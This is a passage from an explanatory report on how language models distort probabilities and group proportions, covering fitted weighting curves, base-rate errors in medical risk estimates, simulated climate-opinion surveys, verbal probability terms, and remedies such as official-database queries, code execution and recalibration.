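Several researchers have fitted weighting curves to models' choices, and the results vary so much that a single value of γ means little. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to choose between the lotteries in each of 35 pairs, 256 times per pair. They switched off reasoning in the open models and told the other two, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to calculate expected values. The table shows their estimates and whether prospect theory described the choices reliably by their standard.

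| Model | γ | Reliable fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.87 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | No |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.89 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.65 | Yes |

If the result is taken literally, GPT-5 mini gave a 10% chance a weight of about 0.1%, whereas people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Qwen2.5 7B also gives them less weight than larger models in its family do, so a model's family doesn't predict how it weights probabilities.

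Wang and colleagues then replaced the numbers with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". To convert each phrase into a percentage, they had each model choose between a stated chance of winning a prize and a chance described by the phrase, and looked for the stated percentage at which it chose each option half the time. They used these values to build lotteries that closely matched the originals. γ changed considerably in most models, usually upward, although it should have stayed about the same if it measured a stable way of treating probabilities. It changed in larger models too, but less. The lotteries matched only approximately, which could explain part of the change.

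*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans and shows how misleading the fitted curve can be even when it fits well. It used three pairs of gambles that resembled classic ones without copying them, to make memorisation less likely. The questions differed in the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices that closely followed the highest average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 or more. For conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku came closest among the leading models, with a correlation of only 0.42 with human choices.

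Yet the fitted values of γ were almost the same for people (0.79), GPT-5.1 (0.81) and Claude Haiku (0.80). An agent that always takes the higher average payoff should have a γ of 1. GPT-5.1 probably got a lower value because, with only three pairs of gambles, several combinations of γ and σ predict the same choices. The groups differed in how consistently they chose. When Ge and colleagues used a different version of prospect theory, the estimate of γ for people fell from 0.79 to 0.13, though the two versions fitted about equally well, so neither number is a good benchmark for whether a model shares the human distortion.

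Much of the conversational models' irrationality also came from factors unrelated to probability. Their choices depended heavily on which option came first and on whether the question was about gains or losses. These factors had almost no effect on reasoning models, and people were closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones in how much the factors affected them.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past outcomes, so that a model had to work out how often each payoff occurred. This made conversational models' choices more like people's and further from those that maximize the average payoff. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, but most of the open reasoning models changed a lot. Some models that choose well when told a payoff has a 70% chance may therefore not do so when shown that it occurred in 14 of 20 past outcomes.

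### Calculation, or a better sense of probability?

In Jhang's experiments, writing out the arithmetic removed most of the error, which suggests that the models had the right numbers but failed to combine them. This doesn't show that reasoning corrects a tendency to treat 1% as larger than it is. A model that writes out 0.01 × 0.9 is using the digits in the prompt, so any such tendency doesn't affect the calculation. The same model might still show it when it has to answer immediately.

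The results for choices are similar. Ge and colleagues compared open models before and after different stages of training, and found that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between the two groups. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation was no substitute for this training. Most of these models chose more rationally when they had to give a one-sentence reason, but asking for a longer mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain. Jhang also found that writing out steps did not always help. A template that asked for a starting figure, an adjustment and a final estimate cut Nemotron's error on the story problems from 24 points to 17 but raised GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25.

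More reasoning may not help when no formula applies. Jhang also described 90 everyday situations, told the models what had happened next, and asked for the probability of that outcome. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 100% every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had made no real errors on the base-rate problems, averaged 75%. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 94% at low effort and 76% at high effort.

These answers may be lower because the model, after reasoning for longer, took the question to be about how likely the outcome was beforehand. If so, the extra reasoning changed what the model was estimating, and it may still have weighed the evidence properly.

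A direct test would give one model the same base-rate problems with and without room to calculate, and fit both the slope and the intercept. If its quick answers had a slope below 1 and the correct intercept, the model would be neglecting base rates and correcting for this when it had room to calculate. If the slope and intercept were both too low by the same proportion, its quick answers would be compressed. Jhang reports only average errors for the models that answered without working through the problem, so the results don't distinguish the two.

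## What distorted proportions would do to advice on policy and risk

Compressed estimates do little harm to someone who only needs to know which of two groups is larger, because compression keeps groups in the right order. They do more harm when someone multiplies an estimated proportion by the size of a population or combines it with other evidence.

### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose a country with 260 million adults plans to pay $1,000 a year to each member of a group that makes up 1% of them. The group has 2.6 million members, so the programme would cost $2.6 billion a year. An official gets an estimate of the group's share from a language model, and the estimate is 9.1%, which is what the rescaling formula gives for a true 1% with a slope of 0.5 and a prior expectation of 50%. The official then budgets about $24 billion for about 24 million people, and legislators may reject a programme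 they could have afforded.

The same curve would leave a programme for a large group short of money. It turns 90% into 75%, so the official would plan for 195 million people instead of 234 million. That error of 39 million people is nearly twice the earlier error of 21 million, but it would be harder to notice because the budget would be off by a sixth rather than by a factor of nine.

In the second case, a doctor asks a model to interpret a positive result from the screening test described earlier, which flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. With a base rate of 1%, the patient has an 8% chance of being ill. The model applies Bayes' rule correctly but takes the base rate to be 9%. The positive result multiplies the odds by 9, from 9/91 (about 0.1) to about 0.9, so the model reports a 47% chance.

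If 10,000 people take the test, 1,080 will test positive and 90 of those will be ill, but the model's figure implies that about 510 are. If doctors use that figure and order a biopsy whenever the risk is above 20%, 990 healthy people will have one. With the right base rate, nobody would have a biopsy based on this test alone. For a common condition, the error gives false reassurance. If 90% of a clinic's patients have the condition and the model assumes 75%, it will report a 25% risk after a negative result when the true risk is 50%.

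A model that recalled the true base rate but gave it half its weight would also report 47%. Halving the log odds of the base rate has the same effect whether it happens when the model recalls the figure or applies Bayes' rule, so the doctor can't tell from the answer which step went wrong. The doctor could find out by stating the base rate in the prompt and seeing whether the answer falls to 8%. The models that Jhang tested in 2026 gave a stated base rate its full weight when they could write out their working. For models like those, the greater risk is an error in a base rate they supply themselves.

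### Estimates of disease and risk

Models have made errors this large on medical questions. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compared OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4 with 553 clinicians, who read short case descriptions and estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. Each model answered every question 100 times. The table shows median answers beside reference ranges from an earlier literature review.

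| Case | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before | 0.2–0.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, after | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before | 1–4.4% | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after | 2–11% | 11% | 69% | 70% |
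| Urinary infection, before | 0–1% | 15% | 26% | 20% |
| Urinary infection, after | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The estimates for urinary infection before the test are even further off than the 9% in the hypothetical case. But compression toward 50% doesn't explain the table, because it can't raise a pneumonia risk of 25–42% to 70%. It would also have raised the smallest figure the most, yet o1-preview got that one right. The models and the clinicians mostly overestimated disease, whether it was rare or fairly common. One possible reason is that in written cases where pneumonia is considered, it usually turns out to be the diagnosis.

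The clinicians' answers about breast cancer closely resemble the screening case. Their median estimate before the test was about 20 times too high. A positive result multiplied their odds by 19, close to the factor of about 25 implied by the middle of the reference ranges, so nearly all of the error in their final estimate of 50% came from the base rate. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake about cardiac ischaemia. Its base rate was right, but a positive result multiplied its odds by about 86, when the reference ranges imply a factor of about 2.5, so giving it the correct base rate would not have helped.

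Smaller models have done worse with real patients. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B how likely each of 660 hospital patients was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. Physicians who reviewed the records judged that 43%, 16% and 11% of the patients had these conditions, respectively. The models' stated percentages were barely better than chance at identifying which patients were ill. Mistral's average calibration error (the gap between the stated risk and the actual rate of illness) rose from 27 points for sepsis to 59 for heart failure, roughly what it would have been if the model had answered 60 or 70% for everyone. The models' token probabilities were always between 32% and 34%, so they hardly changed with the actual rate of illness.

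These errors also changed with details of the prompt. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex, Llama's calibration error for heart failure fell from 77 points to 1. A correction fitted to answers from the first prompt would have made answers to the second much less accurate.

Models' estimates can also differ from the associations in web text. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared GPT-4's estimates of patients' race with real prevalence and with how often web text mentions each disease near words for each racial group. The web text seldom linked tuberculosis with Hispanic people, who have a high rate of it, but GPT-4's estimate for them was relatively high.

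Whether an overestimate does harm depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive-care specialists in predicting a serious complication of a brain haemorrhage. The model was less likely than the specialists to rate patients as low risk, so it missed fewer patients who developed the complication but wrongly flagged more who didn't. According to the study, this was due to a more cautious threshold rather than a better ability to distinguish the two groups.

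### Estimates of public opinion

Policymakers may also use models to find out what people think. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models the profiles of 978 Americans who had taken a climate survey in December 2024. Each profile listed traits such as age, race, income and political ideology, and the models answered 20 of the survey's questions as that person. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

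The models understated how much groups differed in their concern about climate change. They generally overestimated concern in the less concerned groups and underestimated it in the more concerned ones. Kim and colleagues call this compression, in the same sense as da Silva and colleagues did for their simulated populations. For most Black subgroups, however, the models overestimated concern whether it was high or low.

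The models underestimated the concern of very conservative respondents by about 8 points out of 100 relative to moderates, with other traits held constant. Flattened differences alone can't explain this error either, because they would have made these respondents look more concerned than they were. Llama 3 overestimated the concern of conservatives, while GPT-5 underestimated it.

The models also estimated that women were more concerned than men in every racial group. That was true of White and Hispanic respondents, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The largest error was for very conservative Black men, whose concern the models underestimated by 19 points. But the survey included only 105 Black respondents, and about 9% of the whole sample was very conservative, so this result probably comes from only a few people.

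The models' answers had 27.9% less variance than people's. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because people with the same profile can still disagree about climate policy. Chance also makes the averages of small groups of respondents look more spread out than they are, which exaggerates the shortfall.

Kim and colleagues warn that such errors could mislead government. At least seven US federal agencies used AI tools to analyse public comments in 2024, and one tool at the Department of the Interior processes millions of them. An agency that relied on the models' portrayal of women and men might aim its outreach at the wrong people. But a tool that summarises comments works from people's own words, while the models in this study were given only a list of traits, so the findings apply more directly to simulated surveys.

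### How readers interpret words and percentages

Even an accurate estimate can mislead if the model expresses it in words that the reader takes to mean a different probability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability they associated with each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

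The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The probabilities for "unlikely" and "likely" added up to about 96% for the models and 85% for people. This isn't a pull toward the middle, which would have raised "unlikely" and lowered "likely".

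If a model gives probability words the same meaning when it writes as when it reads, a person told that side effects are "unlikely" will imagine a lower risk than the model estimated. A patient told that recovery is "unlikely" will be too pessimistic. The difference between models and people seemed about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

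They also checked whether models use the words consistently. A model chose a word for a given number and then, in a separate request, turned the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Llama 3 8B missed by 28, which is worse than answering 50 every time. The better models, then, are mostly consistent in how they use the words but differ from people, though the human averages are old enough that people's usage may have changed.

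Stating a probability as a number avoids the ambiguity of words, but people may still give a small probability too much weight in their decisions. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried to compensate by applying the inverse of prospect theory's weighting function to the reported probability, so that people would act as if on the true one. With the parameter they used for Americans (γ = 0.71), an exact inverse would change a 1% chance to 0.16%, a 10% chance to 4.5% and a 90% chance to 97%.

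The exact reversal has no simple formula, so they used an approximation:

w⁻¹(p) ≈ p^(1/γ) / (p^(1/γ) + (1−p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ)

It is accurate for small probabilities but too high for large ones. It turns 90% into 99.8% and gives slightly more than 100% for probabilities from about 91% to 99%.

In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and saw the predicted chance that each borrower would repay. The forecasts came from small neural networks, not language models. People's decisions followed the forecasts more closely when Nizri and colleagues had adjusted the probabilities. Correcting the networks' overconfidence without this adjustment made little difference, and neither change affected how much people said they trusted the system.

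A closer match between forecasts and decisions doesn't prove that the decisions were better. Pushing forecasts toward 0% and 100% makes the differences between them larger relative to the noise in people's ratings, which can raise the correlation by itself. A control group saw similar adjusted forecasts paired with random outcomes, and their decisions followed the forecasts less closely. This shows that people noticed whether the forecasts came true, but the larger differences between forecasts could still explain part of the closer match.

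The method is also risky when the adjusted number is used beyond a single decision. A planner who reads "0.16%" and multiplies it by 260 million gets 416,000 people instead of 2.6 million. The adjusted number is suitable only for someone who will act on an impression of it and who distorts probabilities about as much as the average American in the survey used to estimate γ.

### When a distorted source still helps

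As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial in which a chatbot corrects people's estimates of group sizes. The closest work concerns people's estimates of what their political opponents believe. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 Democrats and Republicans talk for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which played a typical member of the other party. Before and after the conversation, participants estimated how that party's members would answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption, on a scale from 1 to 5.

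The chatbot's portrayals were too extreme. Real Republicans averaged 3.7, while the simulated Republican's answers averaged 3.1. But Democrats had started with an even lower estimate, so the conversation still brought them closer to the truth. Across both parties, estimates became more accurate by about 0.4 points. This part of the research had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again.

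The same could happen with group sizes. A model's estimate that 9% of Americans are Muslim is badly wrong, but accepting it would bring someone who believes the figure is 27% closer to the truth, while misleading someone who already knows it is about 1%. Evaluations therefore need to compare a model's estimates with its users' estimates as well as with the true figures.

More accurate estimates may do little to change people's attitudes. Participants also felt warmer toward the other party, but in a separate experiment with Democrats, most of that effect faded within a week. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* reports that correcting Americans' beliefs about the number of immigrants had limited effects on their attitudes. People may also discount a correction if they distrust its source. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes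 an experiment with 2,144 Americans in late 2025 and early 2026. GPT-4.1 was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they had first read that it was politically biased.

### Looking the figure up

People can look up a group's size when an official count exists, but attaching a document or a search engine to a chatbot doesn't guarantee the right number. In *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT on recent growth rates for seven large economies. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026) reports that the answers were correct 34% of the time when the researchers repeated the request in one conversation and 17% when they used separate conversations. Accuracy was 14% with the source publication loaded, though that condition had only five requests.

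Search adds another problem because the software must first choose which pages to read. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* quotes a researcher who calls that choice "slightly arbitrary". The chosen page may give last year's figure or define the group differently.

In the IMF's own tool, also called StatGPT, the language model turns the user's question into a structured query, and an official database returns the published figure. Because the model doesn't produce the number itself, this should remove both faulty recall and any distortion in writing the answer, provided that the query specifies the right series. The database can't supply a figure for a group that nobody has counted.

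Showing a figure's source and date lets the reader check it, though it doesn't make the figure more accurate. A planner who sees that a share comes from a 2010 census can tell an outdated figure from a distorted one. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) notes that the basis for trust changes when users can't see who produced a number, and suggests that statistical offices monitor how others restate their figures.

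### Counts and complements

Asking a model for a count as well as a percentage can reveal an error if the model produces the two separately. If it estimates that a group makes up 9% of 260 million adults but gives the group's size as 2.6 million, the figures conflict and the user knows to investigate. If the model instead calculates the count from its own percentage, it will give about 23 million, and the figures will agree even if both are wrong. It is therefore better to ask for the count in a new conversation. Counts also make a risk easier to understand, since "90 of the 1,080 people who test positive are ill" is harder to misread than "8%".

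Asking what share of adults are outside the group would not expose the error in the budget case, because the two errors cancel when the prior expectation is 50%. Splitting the population into three or more groups would reveal a problem, but not which figure is wrong.

### Recalibrating the answers

Recalibration, such as Platt scaling, applies the same correction to every answer. If a model's estimates have a slope of 0.5 and a prior expectation of 50%, doubling their log odds restores the true values, so an estimate of 9% becomes 1%. But if the model had correctly recalled a figure of 9% from a census, the same correction would also turn that into 1%. The official in the first case would then plan for about 2.5 million people when there are 23.4 million.

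Such mistakes could easily outnumber the successes. Suppose a model recalls the shares of 80 out of 100 groups correctly and compresses its estimates for the other 20, which are obscure. A correction fitted to those 20 and applied to all 100 would repair 20 answers and distort nearly all of the other 80, because it leaves only a share of 50% unchanged. Doubling the log odds also doubles any random error in them. At a slope of 0.24, like that of YouGov's respondents, the correction would multiply random error by about four.

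A fixed correction curve also works only if the errors stay the same across questions and across repeated runs of the same prompt. The errors in the simulated psychiatric patients varied in both cases. Keough found that corrections for each trait separately didn't add up to the right correction for a combination of traits. When a model answered the same prompt twice, a third of the patients moved to a different category of severity, and one in five crossed the threshold for treatment.

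### Finding the fault first

The right remedy depends on whether the model lacks the correct figure or has it but still answers incorrectly. The table shows how a user could tell which problem it is and what should help in each case.

| Fault | How to recognise it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the figure | The error disappears when the prompt states the figure | Querying an official source |
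| The model distorts a figure it has | The error remains when the prompt states the figure | Copying the figure by software, or changing the answer format |
| The model combines correct figures wrongly | The inputs are right but the result is wrong | Running the calculation as code |
| The reader misinterprets a correct figure | The figure is right but the reader restates it wrongly | A number and a count instead of a word |

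More information doesn't always help, as a recent test of a language model on a medical task shows. In *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, Heston and Hwang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a points system that doctors use to judge the risk of a blood clot in the lungs. When they listed the system's components without naming it, the model gave the exact published points for every component in all 20 trials. They then described all 384 possible patients and asked the model to rate each as low, intermediate or high risk.

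The ratings agreed with the score for 42% of patients when the description listed every finding as present or absent, and for 63% when it listed only those present. The model rated 24% of the high-risk patients as low risk with the longer description, but only 1% with the shorter one. Some disagreement with the score is legitimate, because Heston and Hwang never told the model to use it. But the patients were the same in both versions, so the wording shouldn't have changed their ratings. In 2 to 3% of comparisons, the model also rated one patient as lower risk than another, even though the first had all of the second's risk factors and at least one more.

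A few lines of code to add up the points would have fixed this, but giving the model the points again would not, since it already had them. Mathematica's *Trusting your LLM* similarly found that models analysed statistical data much more accurately when they could run code. When they relied on reasoning alone, their errors were often large enough to change a decision.

Recalibration makes most sense when there is no official figure to look up and the model's errors follow a stable curve, which might be the case when estimating support for a new policy. The user would first need to test the model on similar questions with known answers, using the same prompt and model version, and then check the correction on questions not used to fit it.
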